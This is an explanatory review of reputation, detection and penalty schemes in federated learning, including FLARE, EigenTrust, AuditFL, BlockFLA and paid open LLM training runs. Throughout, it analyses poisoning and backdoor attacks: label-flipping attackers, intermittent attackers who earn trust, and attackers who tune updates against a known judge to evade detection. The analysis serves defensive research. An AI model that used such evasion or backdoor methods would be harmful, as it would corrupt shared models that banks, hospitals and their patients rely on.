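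Younesi and colleagues tested FLARE with 100 clients, varying the malicious share from 5% to 30%. When attackers sent random noise on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 92.2% to 85.1% over that range. Without partial exclusion it fell to 76.7%, a larger drop than removing any other component caused. Reducing a doubtful client's weight seems to work much better than trusting it either fully or not at all.

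It is harder to tell how well FLARE identifies attackers. Younesi and colleagues don't report a false-positive rate, and the table of F1-scores they present as a measure of detection probably measures how well the model classifies images. An F1-score for detection would combine the share of flagged clients that are malicious with the share of malicious clients that the system flags. But the table gives 0.958 for handwritten digits with no attack, when there were no malicious clients to find. Under ALIE, an attack that keeps harmful updates within the normal spread of honest ones, the table gives 0.226 for photographs of house numbers and 0.293 for CIFAR-10, which match the model's accuracy of 22.6% and 29.3% in those tests.

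A footnote gives an F1-score of about 0.92 for detecting malicious clients, from the runs used to choose some settings. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, that score could mean missing three attackers and accusing no honest clients, or catching all 20 attackers but also accusing three or four honest clients, which is a very different result for accountability.

FLARE would probably not expose the attackers in the digit example. They mislabel 1s in every round, so their updates are consistent with their past ones. They also take part every time, and their updates needn't be further from the average than those of an honest client whose data contains only one digit. But an honest clinic with an unreliable internet connection would lose points for timing.

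### Blaming everyone in the round

FLARE lets clients add noise to their updates for privacy, but the server still has to examine each one. Assumpcao and Villas (2024), in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, avoid this by judging only the combined model, so their method works with secure aggregation. Each round proceeds as follows:

1. The server draws a group of clients, favouring those with higher reputations.
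2. These clients test the current model on their own data and report their loss, a measure of its error.
3. If the average loss is more than 25% above that of the last approved model, the server restores that model and multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in the previous round by a penalty factor.
4. Otherwise, it approves the model and multiplies their reputations by a recovery factor, up to a maximum of 1.
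5. The clients in the group with the highest losses train next, because the model has most to learn from them.

Suppose the penalty factor is 0.5 and the recovery factor is 1.1. If an honest client trains beside an attacker, its reputation falls from 1 to 0.5. It recovers to 0.97 after seven good rounds and reaches 1 after the eighth. Assumpcao and Villas chose much more lenient factors, 0.85 and 1.2, which return the reputation to 1 after one good round.

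This punishes the whole group, but the groups change, so over time the record can distinguish the attacker from clients that merely trained with it. In tests with 12 clients, one of which sent random noise or reversed updates, the attacker's reputation settled around 0.05 while honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above. For its reputation to fall that far, the attacker must have spoiled at least about 18 rounds, all of which the server had to discard.

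The method catches only attacks that raise the reported loss sharply. Each approved model becomes the new baseline, so an attack that raised the loss by 20% a round would pass every time and more than double the loss in four rounds.

In the digit example, the reported loss might even fall. The attackers would test the model on their own mislabelled images, and it would do better on those as it learned to read 1s as 7s. Only the honest client that holds the 1s would report a worse result. The server would then approve the damaged models and raise the attackers' reputations.

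### How long a record takes to build

Rahmati and Rahmati (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation*, measured how quickly a reputation system responds. In their simulation of 50 industrial organisations, a fifth of the clients began reversing their updates at round 10. Every client started with a reputation of 1, and the server updated it by

$$r_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,r_{\text{old}} + 0.1\,s$$

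where $s$ is the cosine similarity between the client's update and an average that leaves out extreme values. The server halves $s$ if the update is unusually long or short. It identified the attackers within 15 to 20 rounds, and their reputations were below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85.

A cryptographic proof can identify a malicious client much faster than reputation can. Under PeerReview, a client that signs two conflicting messages is exposed as soon as somebody compares them, regardless of its record. Reputation is slower because each piece of evidence is weak, but it can respond to conduct that breaks no checkable rule.

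However, more rounds don't correct a biased test. If a client's similarity to the average is always 0.3, the formula moves its reputation towards 0.3 and keeps it there. An honest hospital with rare data could have a similarity this low, and its bad reputation would look more settled the longer it took part.

Rahmati and Rahmati also say that their server sees only masked updates. They don't explain how it can then measure each client's similarity, so their results don't show that this kind of scoring works with secure aggregation.

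### EigenTrust

All these systems rely on the server to keep the scores. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, by Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, describes an alternative for peer-to-peer file-sharing networks, which often have no such server. The participants, or peers, rate one another, and ratings from trusted peers carry more weight.

Each peer $i$ counts its good downloads from peer $j$ and subtracts the bad ones to get $s_{ij}$. It treats negative totals as 0, then divides by the sum, so that every peer has the same total amount of trust to give:

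$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max(s_{ij},0)}{\sum_k \max(s_{ik},0)}$$

Everyone's trust then flows through these ratings. If $t_i$ is the current trust in peer $i$, the next value for peer $j$ is

$$t_j^{\text{new}} = (1-a)\sum_i c_{ij}\,t_i + a\,p_j$$

The peers repeat this until the values stop changing, which took fewer than ten repetitions in a simulated network of 1,000 peers. The last term gives a fixed share $a$ of all trust to a few peers chosen in advance, such as the network's designers.

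A small example shows why that term is needed. Alice gives 90% of her trust to Bob and 10% to Xavier, who once sent her a good file. Bob gives all his trust to Alice. Xavier and his accomplice Yves give all their trust to each other. With $a = 0$, a tenth of Alice's trust passes to Xavier at each step and never returns, so the two accomplices end up with all the trust. If $a$ is 0.2 and Alice is the peer trusted in advance, the final values are 0.47 for Alice, 0.34 for Bob, 0.10 for Xavier and 0.08 for Yves.

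No peer calculates its own score. Several other peers, called score managers, each calculate it and settle disagreements by majority vote. The network assigns score managers by hashing the peer's identifier, so a peer can't choose its own. Kamvar and colleagues found that EigenTrust cut bad downloads to about 10% of the total, even when up to 70% of peers independently offered bad files. Honest peers' mistakes accounted for most of the remaining bad downloads. But that test assumed the scores were calculated correctly. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that a coordinated group with more than 40% of the peers could influence the vote.

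EigenTrust distributes the work of keeping scores among peers, but somebody still has to choose which peers to trust in advance. Kamvar and colleagues call these pre-trusted peers essential and warn that none should belong to a malicious group.

Federated learning also lacks the evidence that EigenTrust uses. Someone who downloads a song can hear whether it is the right one, but a client normally doesn't see another client's update. Even if the clients in the digit example exchanged models, only three of them would have images of 1s to test the models on, and two of those three are attackers.

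### The co-utility protocol

In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) instead divide the work between a model manager and randomly assigned peers. The manager, which does the server's job, decides whether each update is good or bad without knowing who sent it. The peers keep the reputations. "Co-utility" means that following the protocol is in every rational participant's interest.

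A client encrypts its update so that only the manager can read it, then signs the message and hands it to another client. That client either submits it to the manager or signs it and passes it on. If the manager finds the update bad, the peers that keep the submitter's reputation ask where it came from. The submitter escapes punishment by showing the previous client's signature, and the inquiry moves to that client. The inquiry ends when a client has no earlier signature to show, and that client loses $\delta$ points.

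When an update is good, its sender and the first client to forward it each gain $\delta/2$ in reputation. Clients therefore have a reason to forward one another's updates, but not updates from clients with low reputations, because those updates are more likely to be bad. Newcomers start with a reputation of 0. At the end of each round, if any client's reputation exceeds 1, the peers divide every reputation by the highest one, so a client that stops contributing gradually loses reputation.

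Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues simulated 100 clients for 500 rounds with $\delta = 0.01$. Ninety always sent good updates, and the other ten did so only 20% of the time. Two clients switched behaviour at round 100. The one that turned bad took about 160 rounds to settle at the bad clients' average reputation, and the one that reformed took about 260 rounds to reach the good clients' average.

Reputation changes slowly enough to discourage offenders from starting again under new names. But a trusted client can also do considerable damage after it turns malicious, and an honest newcomer must wait a long time for full standing.

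These results show how reputation follows conduct once the manager can recognise bad updates. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues suggest flagging updates that are unusually far from the centre of the batch, but acknowledge that such methods work poorly when clients' data differ widely. The simplest version sets the cutoff at the distance that three quarters of the updates fall within, so it flags about a quarter of them in every round, even if every client is honest.

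### Attackers who behave well most of the time

An attacker can behave well in some rounds to earn trust and attack in others. How often it can attack and still be trusted depends on how much trust it gains in a good round and loses in a bad one. The table assumes that the server recognises every bad round.

| Scoring rule | Good round | Bad round | Share of bad rounds that leaves the score steady |
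|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE | +0.05 | −0.15 | 25% |
| Assumpcao and Villas | × 1.2 | × 0.85 | 53% |
| The harsher factors above | × 1.1 | × 0.5 | 12% |

If the server recognises only half the bad rounds, these shares double. Younesi and colleagues tested intermittent attackers that attacked 30% of the time, slightly more than FLARE's gains and losses would allow. It isn't clear how much those gains and losses matter, though, because the published pseudocode recalculates a client's score from the three components whenever the client takes part.

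Under collective blame, harsher penalties also fall on honest clients. If six of twelve clients are chosen at random to train each round, and one of the twelve is an attacker, an honest client will train alongside the attacker in 45% of the rounds it joins. Its reputation can withstand being penalized that often under the factors used by Assumpcao and Villas, but not under the harsher ones. With two attackers the figure is 73%, so honest clients would lose reputation under either set of factors until the attackers' reputations fell far enough to keep them out of most rounds.

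Defenders of reputation can reply that an attacker does less harm if it has to behave well most of the time. Assumpcao and Villas's server also discards the rounds it recognises as bad, so an attacker that spoils every other round mostly just slows training down. This reply is less convincing near the end of training, because a client that has behaved well for 2,990 of 3,000 rounds has almost no future influence to lose.

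### False accusations

A coalition may also try to ruin an honest client's reputation. EigenTrust limits this by treating negative ratings as 0, so the coalition can withhold trust from a peer but can't cancel the trust that others give it. The drawback, which Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge, is that ratings don't distinguish a peer that cheated the rater from one the rater has never met.

Collective blame is easier to abuse. Suppose nine clients test a model, the last approved loss was 0.5, and eight of them honestly report 0.5 again. If the ninth falsely reports 1.7, the average rises to 0.63, just over the limit of 0.625. The server then discards a good model and penalises everyone who trained it. The false report would not look absurd, because random guessing among six answers, the number used in Assumpcao and Villas's experiments, gives a loss of about 1.8.

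The server could use the median report instead, which one dishonest client can hardly change. But if one honest hospital correctly reported that the model had stopped working for its patients, its report would also have little effect.

In the co-utility protocol, the manager can't easily target a client because it doesn't know whose update it is judging. This protection is weaker when clients' data are distinctive. In the digit example, an update that only contains information about 3s must come from the client that holds the 3s, no matter how many other clients forwarded it.

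The peers that keep the scores could also lie. If each client in the digit example had three randomly chosen score keepers, the honest client with the 1s would have a 5.5% chance of getting both attackers as keepers. They could then outvote the third keeper and set that client's reputation as they liked.

### False identities that vouch for one another

Sybils can raise a reputation as well as ruin one. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation system is Sybil-proof. A system is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are.

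The theorem holds because an attacker can create a false identity for every participant and have these identities copy the real participants' ratings of one another. A rule that ignores names gives the copy and the original the same scores, so the highest-scoring false identity ties with the highest-scoring honest participant. The theorem shows that an attack always exists, but not that it is always easy. Copying a network of a million members would take a million false identities.

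A system can fall outside the theorem by treating some participants differently, for example by measuring trust outward from a chosen starting point. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) report in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman show certain asymmetric systems are Sybil-proof. Stannat and colleagues propose stricter requirements to resist what they call strongly beneficial Sybil attacks.

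EigenTrust is asymmetric because it favours the peers trusted in advance, but it still rewards peers for inventing false friends. In the earlier example, Xavier's score would be 0.04 if he had no accomplice and gave all his trust to Alice. By inventing Yves and exchanging trust with him, Xavier raises his score to 0.10, and Yves gets another 0.08.

One way to prevent this is to treat ratings as pipes of limited capacity and define a peer's reputation as the most trust that can flow to it from the client asking. However many identities Xavier invents, none can receive more trust than honest peers send into his group. But because the score depends on who is asking, two honest clients may score the same peer differently. This is reasonable when each is choosing whom to deal with, but awkward when the whole group must decide whether to expel somebody.

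In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) study the trade-offs between generality, trustlessness and Sybil resistance in decentralised reputation systems. They call their own system "Sybil tolerant", a more modest claim than being Sybil-proof.

### What a low score justifies

A low reputation suggests that a client's next update may be harmful. That is enough to justify giving the update less weight, because the server has to choose some weight and a mistake does little damage if the client can recover.

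Exclusion is harder to justify, since it can prevent a client from ever improving its record. In FLARE's published pseudocode, a client whose score is below the cutoff loses another 0.15 each round, whether or not it takes part. The server recalculates the score if it selects the client again, but it favours clients with high scores, so the client may wait a long time for a chance to recover. Rahmati and Rahmati reserve 30% of the places in each round for clients chosen at random from outside the top-ranked group, and EigenTrust gives peers with no trust a 10% chance of being chosen. A temporary exclusion followed by a trial at low weight would also give clients a chance to improve their record.

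The record from which a client's score is computed can be stronger evidence than the score. Suppose a public random seed picked half the clients each round, and one client trained in all of the first 18 spoiled rounds. A given uninvolved client would have about a one in 262,000 chance of being picked for all of them. The record would be good evidence that the client's updates had something to do with the damage, and outsiders who trusted the loss reports could check it without seeing any updates.

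Even an accurate low score wouldn't show that the client had done anything wrong. The referral centre with rare cases might be present in every spoiled round because its correct diagnoses raise the other hospitals' reported losses. Its low score would correctly predict that including it will make those hospitals' results worse.

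## Who judges and punishes when no single party is trusted

After a client gets a low score, somebody still has to decide whether to expel it or take its money. If the participants don't trust the server to decide, they have to decide together. They can agree in advance which signed messages prove a fault, so that anyone who holds the messages can check the verdict alone. Or they can vote on whether the client did harm. A vote can deal with many more kinds of misconduct, but the majority may be wrong.

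### Two conflicting signatures

Suppose the twelve clients in the digit example and their server want a common record of the model each round produced. In a typical agreement protocol, members sign the hash of a proposed model, and the model becomes final once enough of them, called a quorum, have signed. Their signatures form a certificate that anyone can check.

Many such protocols have $n = 3f+1$ members, tolerate $f$ faulty ones, and require $2f+1$ signatures. If two different models both become final for the same round, the two certificates contain $4f+2$ signatures from only $3f+1$ members. The number of members who signed both is therefore at least

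$$(2f+1) + (2f+1) - (3f+1) = f+1$$

With thirteen members, $f$ is 4 and a quorum is nine, so at least five members signed both models. If the protocol allows only one signature per round, the two certificates prove that those members broke the rules. *Accountability and Reconfiguration* (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021) describes this reasoning and presents a system built on a similar idea.

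Even if twelve of the thirteen members were dishonest, they could not make the last one appear to have signed two models without forging its signature or stealing its key, so it doesn't matter how many members believe the accusation. Some protocols let an honest member change its vote when a first attempt fails, and the evidence must then show that nothing justified the change.

Smaller quorums expose fewer culprits. Many organisations use protocols with less overhead, such as Raft, that tolerate crashed machines but not dishonest ones. These protocols need only a simple majority to reach a decision, and two majorities of seven among thirteen members may share only one member. *CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) adds signatures and hashes to such protocols. If honest members' records conflict, an auditor who collects everyone's records can prove that at least one member cheated,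 and others can check the proof without collecting the records themselves.

PeerReview could do this too, but it keeps a signed record of every message. CFT-Forensics keeps only what is needed to explain a conflict, so it uses 58% less communication than PeerReview while members copy new entries. In tests on Raft, it reached 87.8% of the normal peak throughput and added 44 milliseconds of delay.

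These proofs mainly cover disagreement. If nine of the thirteen members sign a model that omits the honest 1s, and nobody signs another, there is only one certificate, so nothing conflicts with it. The signatures alone would not reveal the omission, though repeating the server's averaging might. A member that refuses to sign anything gives the others grounds for suspicion but no proof.

Once proof exists, the group can remove the culprits without voting on their guilt. In the system Freitas de Souza and colleagues propose, honest members ignore an exposed member, and the users can replace it and merge the conflicting records. Honest members who leave destroy their old signing keys, so that someone who corrupts them later can't sign in the old group's name. The group could merge two lists of accepted updates by keeping every update on either list. Two different models are harder to merge,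 so the group would probably have to return to the last model it agreed on.

### A vote on whether an update is harmful

Signing two models is wrong regardless of what they contain, but a group that votes on whether an update is harmful has to decide what the model should learn. VeilFL's committees avoid that decision because they reveal a name only after the log contains enough faults.

Suppose each client in the digit example votes for an update if it improves the model on that client's own images. The honest client with the 3s would usually vote only for itself, since an update from the client with the 4s pushes the model towards "4". The attackers would vote for themselves and each other, and the honest client with the 7s would probably vote for both of them, because their updates push the model towards "7". Each attacker would then have three votes out of twelve, more than most honest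 clients, and a majority rule would reject everyone.

Testing every update on the same public data avoids some of this. Carney, Dagher and colleagues (2025), in *FIDELIS*, have clients choose a common test, called a judge model, and then vote on each update:

1. The party that wants the model supplies a starting model and a public dataset.
2. Each client trains on the public data and records how the gradients behave, using 45 summary numbers. It repeats this several times to simulate other clients, then trains a judge to recognise unusual results. The judge is an isolation forest, which treats a result as unusual if a few random divisions of the data are enough to separate it from the rest.
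3. The clients run every judge on a clean part of the public data. They pass a judge if it calls those data normal, and the judge with the most passes wins. Encryption hides the individual votes.
4. The clients run the winning judge on every update and vote on the results. An update needs more than half the votes to enter the average.

In the step 4 vote, every honest client applies the same judge to the same update and public data, so they should all get the same answer if they also use the same batches and rounding. The vote stops a dishonest minority from misreporting the judge's answer, but more votes add no evidence that the answer is right. Repeating the calculation, as validators do when everyone has the same data, could even expose a client that misreports.

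The choice of judge matters much more. The test in step 3 checks whether a judge accepts normal updates but not whether it detects malicious ones, so a judge that labeled every update normal would get a perfect score. An attacker could submit such a judge and tie with the best one from an honest client, and the published method doesn't say how to break a tie. All clients can also see the winning judge, which never changes during training, so an attacker could test updates against it before submitting them.

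Carney and colleagues tested FIDELIS on pictures of cats and dogs, with 50, 100 and 150 clients. A quarter of the clients were malicious and relabelled dogs as cats in 35% of their data. After the early rounds, the judge caught about 95% to 100% of the bad updates. The shared model's accuracy stayed above 98% with up to 35% of clients malicious.

The F1-score, which also counts false alarms, was mostly between 70% and 75%. If it measures the detection of malicious updates, a run with 100 clients would have rejected updates from about 15 to 21 of the 75 honest ones. Those rejections did the model little harm because the honest clients had similar pictures and could replace one another, but a judge that makes so many errors would be a poor basis for taking deposits. The judge would probably do worse in the digit example, where its public data would contain all ten digits and each honest client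 has only one.

Carney and colleagues assume that malicious clients are a minority. If seven of twelve clients were malicious, they could reject the other five's updates in every round, and the votes would still be recorded as properly conducted.

### What AuditFL settles

To punish people financially, a system must first hold their money. A deposit meets this need and also acts as an entry price. *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026) uses a program on a public ledger to hold deposits and pay rewards. It keeps the server, called the task coordinator, but makes the server's decisions public.

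The coordinator starts by publishing the task's rules, deadlines and deposit, along with an identifier for the first model (its hash), and puts money in a reward pool. The models and updates themselves stay in ordinary storage outside the ledger. Each round then runs as follows:

1. A client locks a deposit and receives a ticket, which entitles it to submit one update.
2. It trains on its own data, stores the update, and publishes the update's identifier under that ticket.
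3. After the deadline, the coordinator fetches the updates, discards any in the wrong format, scores the rest and averages those it accepts.
4. The coordinator publishes the new model's identifier, the scores, and a list of tickets that deserve refunds.
5. The ledger checks that the tickets are valid and works out the payments, which the clients then claim.

| What the client does | Deposit | Reward |
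|---|---|---|
| Takes a ticket but publishes nothing | Lost | None |
| Publishes an identifier for an update that the coordinator can't retrieve | Lost | None |
| Submits an update in the wrong format | Lost | None |
| Submits a usable update that earns no score | Returned | None |
| Submits a usable update that scores well | Returned | A share of the pool |

In one scoring rule that Balla and Lalis suggest, update $j$ earns $s_j = \max(0, \Delta_j)\,w_j$. Here $\Delta_j$ is the improvement on the coordinator's test data, and $w_j$ reflects how much data the client has, up to a cap. If the round's pool is $R$, the client receives

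$$R\,\frac{s_j^{\gamma}}{\sum_u s_u^{\gamma}}$$

The coordinator sets $\gamma$ between 1 and 2 when it lists the task. If two clients score 3 and 1 and the pool is $100, they receive $75 and $25 with $\gamma = 1$, or $90 and $10 with $\gamma = 2$.

Balla and Lalis tested the system on handwritten digits, with 12 rounds, up to 200 clients and uneven data. The ledger was a local copy of Ethereum, so the tests don't show how long a public network would take. A run with 200 clients needed 5,026 transactions and 829.7 million units of gas, a measure of the work a ledger does. Reserving tickets and publishing identifiers used 87% of the gas, or about 300,000 units per client per round. The models and updates in storage totaled 144.9 megabytes, compared with 0.16 megabytes for the identifiers.

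AuditFL didn't change the shared model's accuracy at all, because it didn't change the averaging. In further tests with 50 clients, training continued even when up to half of them dropped out, sent invalid updates or sent updates that nobody could retrieve. Accuracy changed by no more than a few tenths of a percentage point.

None of those tests involved a poisoned update in a valid format. Balla and Lalis acknowledge that AuditFL has no defence of its own against poisoning, and they expect designers to add one. The attackers in the digit example would get their deposits back every round, and could even earn a reward if their backdoored update also improved the model on ordinary digits. If the suggested scoring rule behaved like RONI, the test on trusted data that Fung and colleagues tried, nine of the ten honest clients would earn nothing.

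The coordinator still does the averaging and scoring. As with PeerReview's logs, an outsider can repeat the averaging, and the scoring too if the test data are public. If the test data are private, the outsider can't check the scores themselves, only that the payments match them. The outsider must also be able to read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents.

A dishonest coordinator could use the refund list to punish an honest client. It could claim it couldn't retrieve the client's update and leave the ticket off the list. An auditor who later found the update in storage couldn't easily prove it was available at the deadline. None of AuditFL's six kinds of transaction lets a client contest the loss. The protocol also doesn't require a deposit from the coordinator, so proof that it averaged wrongly would damage its reputation but wouldn't trigger a fine.

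### Who detects the attacker

*BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) goes further than AuditFL by fining clients that plant backdoors. A private ledger, open only to members, stores and averages the updates. A public ledger holds clients' deposits and a hash of every update. *BlockFLA* splits the work this way because public ledgers were too slow. In tests, uploading 300 million parameters took over 1,300 seconds on Ethereum and 64 seconds on the private ledger.

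Any client can accuse another. The system first compares the accused client's stored updates with the public hashes and fines the client if they don't match. If they match, the accuser gets temporary access to the updates and runs a detection program. A confirmed attacker's deposit goes to the remaining clients, and an accuser whose claim fails loses its deposit.

The detection program starts after somebody has found the backdoor. It needs the attacker's trigger, the class under attack and the wrong answer that the trigger produces. The accuser replays the training and looks for rounds in which the backdoor got stronger. For those rounds, the accuser finds the parameters that matter most to the backdoor and measures how much each client changed them. The accuser suspects the clients with the largest changes, but has to assume how many attackers there are.

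With ten clients and one attacker, the attacker ranked first. The margin was wide when clients had similar data, but with uneven data the attacker scored 0.78 and the highest-scoring honest client scored 0.67. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the top ten were all attackers when data were similar. When data were uneven, four of the top five were attackers but the next five were all honest, so fining the top ten would have punished six honest clients and missed six attackers.

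The program might also accuse the wrong client in the digit example, because it measures how much a client changed the important parameters but not in which direction. The honest client with the 1s changes many of the same parameters as the attackers, because its training pushes against their changes.

BlockFLow, which Mugunthan, Rahman and Kagal proposed in 2020, uses audits and a public ledger to reward clients for good contributions, according to Balla and Lalis. Desai and colleagues criticize it for not dealing with backdoors. Their own system deals with backdoors only after somebody discovers the trigger, and it isn't as free of central authority as its design suggests, because whoever sets up the private ledger decides who may join.

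### Paying strangers to train language models

Open training runs that pay strangers real money provide evidence from outside the laboratory. Lidin and colleagues used a scoring system called Gauntlet in their 1.2-billion-parameter run, and *Covenant-72B* used it for a much larger model. Both ran on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays participants in tokens for AI work. In another Bittensor project, *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (2025), validators also measure each participant's contribution, and pay is proportional to the work.

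In Gauntlet, a validator calculates how much a participant's update $\Delta$ would improve the current model $\theta$ on some text $D$:

$$L(\theta; D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta; D)$$

Here $L$ is the model's error and $\beta$ is a small step size. The result varies a lot from round to round, so the validator ranks the participants it has tested and updates a rating for each, similar to a chess rating.

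Participants can see one another's updates, so one could copy another's work. To discourage this, Gauntlet assigns each participant different text in each round. The validator measures how much a participant's update improves the model on its assigned text and on random text. It records +1 if the improvement is greater on the assigned text and −1 otherwise, and keeps a running average. A participant that trained on its assigned text should usually get +1, while a copier should get it only about half the time. If an honest participant passes 80% of these tests, its average settles near 0.6, while a copier's stays near 0. The participant's score is this average multiplied by its rating, so a copier earns little.

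This works because the training text is public and the validator decides who trains on what. A hospital's scans are private and no validator assigns them, so the test doesn't carry over to them. Even with public text, the test is statistical, so one failure doesn't prove that anyone copied.

| | Lidin and colleagues | *Covenant-72B* |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 1.2 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
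| Participants | Anyone who registered | At least 70 over the run, 24.4 active on average |
| Updates used per round | The top 15 | 16.9 on average, at most 20 |

Neither paper reports how many participants cheated. In *Covenant-72B*, an average of 7.5 active participants per round did not contribute to the model, but these included spares and participants with poor updates as well as suspected copiers. Lidin and colleagues report that scaling all updates to the same size greatly reduced the effect of faulty or malicious participants, but give no numbers. They also acknowledge that some malicious behaviour could escape the scoring, and that one bad update could do damage before the participant's score fell. A backdoor might well escape the scoring, since it need not affect the model's performance on ordinary text.

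Validators on Bittensor must lock up tokens, which they can lose for dishonest behaviour, and the blockchain combines scores from several validators. But in the 1.2-billion-parameter run, the validator with the most tokens at stake chose which updates went into the model. Lidin and colleagues did this for simplicity and say that validators could share the job in later versions. Outsiders could read the updates and the training text, so they could at least check the scores if they knew which text the validator had used.

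Whoever controls the payments can also punish people without a verdict. Covenant AI, which led the 72-billion-parameter run, later left Bittensor. According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* ("Serious accusations against Bittensor"), Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of having far more control than the network's image suggested. Covenant complained of suspended token payments and lost moderation rights. BTC-ECHO noted that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. If they are true, the network scored participants but had no effective way to protect them from the people who ran it.

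### Wrongful fines, appeals and deposits

A client convicted of signing two conflicting messages has few grounds for appeal, because anyone can check the signatures. Its main defence would be that somebody stole its key. A client convicted by a vote or a ranking has a much better case for an appeal, but the same clients using the same test would probably reach the same verdict. The referral centre with rare data would need a new reviewer for its scans, perhaps a specialist whom all the hospitals had accepted before the dispute began.

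BlockFLA's penalty for failed accusations protects clients from nuisance claims, but it also discourages good ones. If the honest client with the 1s accused the attackers and the detection program ranked that client above them, it would lose its deposit even though its accusation was correct. A system could instead suspend payments during an inquiry, give the accused time to reply, and take the deposit only if others can check the proof. An honest client would then lose less from a mistaken suspicion.

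A deposit also has to be large enough to deter an attack. Suppose each attacker would gain $10,000 and has a 40% chance of losing its deposit, the rate that fining the ten top-ranked clients would have produced in BlockFLA's hardest test. The deposit would have to exceed $25,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. BlockFLA also shares the fines among the remaining clients, including the attackers it missed, which raises the minimum deposit to $30,000. At that level, the six honest clients fined by mistake would lose a total of $180,000.

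The harm can easily exceed any deposit that honest clients would accept. If a bank used the digit classifier to read cheques, misreading a 1 as a 7 could turn $1,000 into $7,000, and one such cheque would be worth more to an attacker than a $5,000 deposit. Hospitals might face even larger claims from patients, and the attacker's deposit would cover only part of them.

Desai and colleagues want to punish attackers even when somebody finds the backdoor after training, but BlockFLA returns the deposits when training ends. Keeping the deposits for another year would leave money to confiscate, but at 5% annual interest, every honest client with a $30,000 deposit would lose $1,500 in interest.
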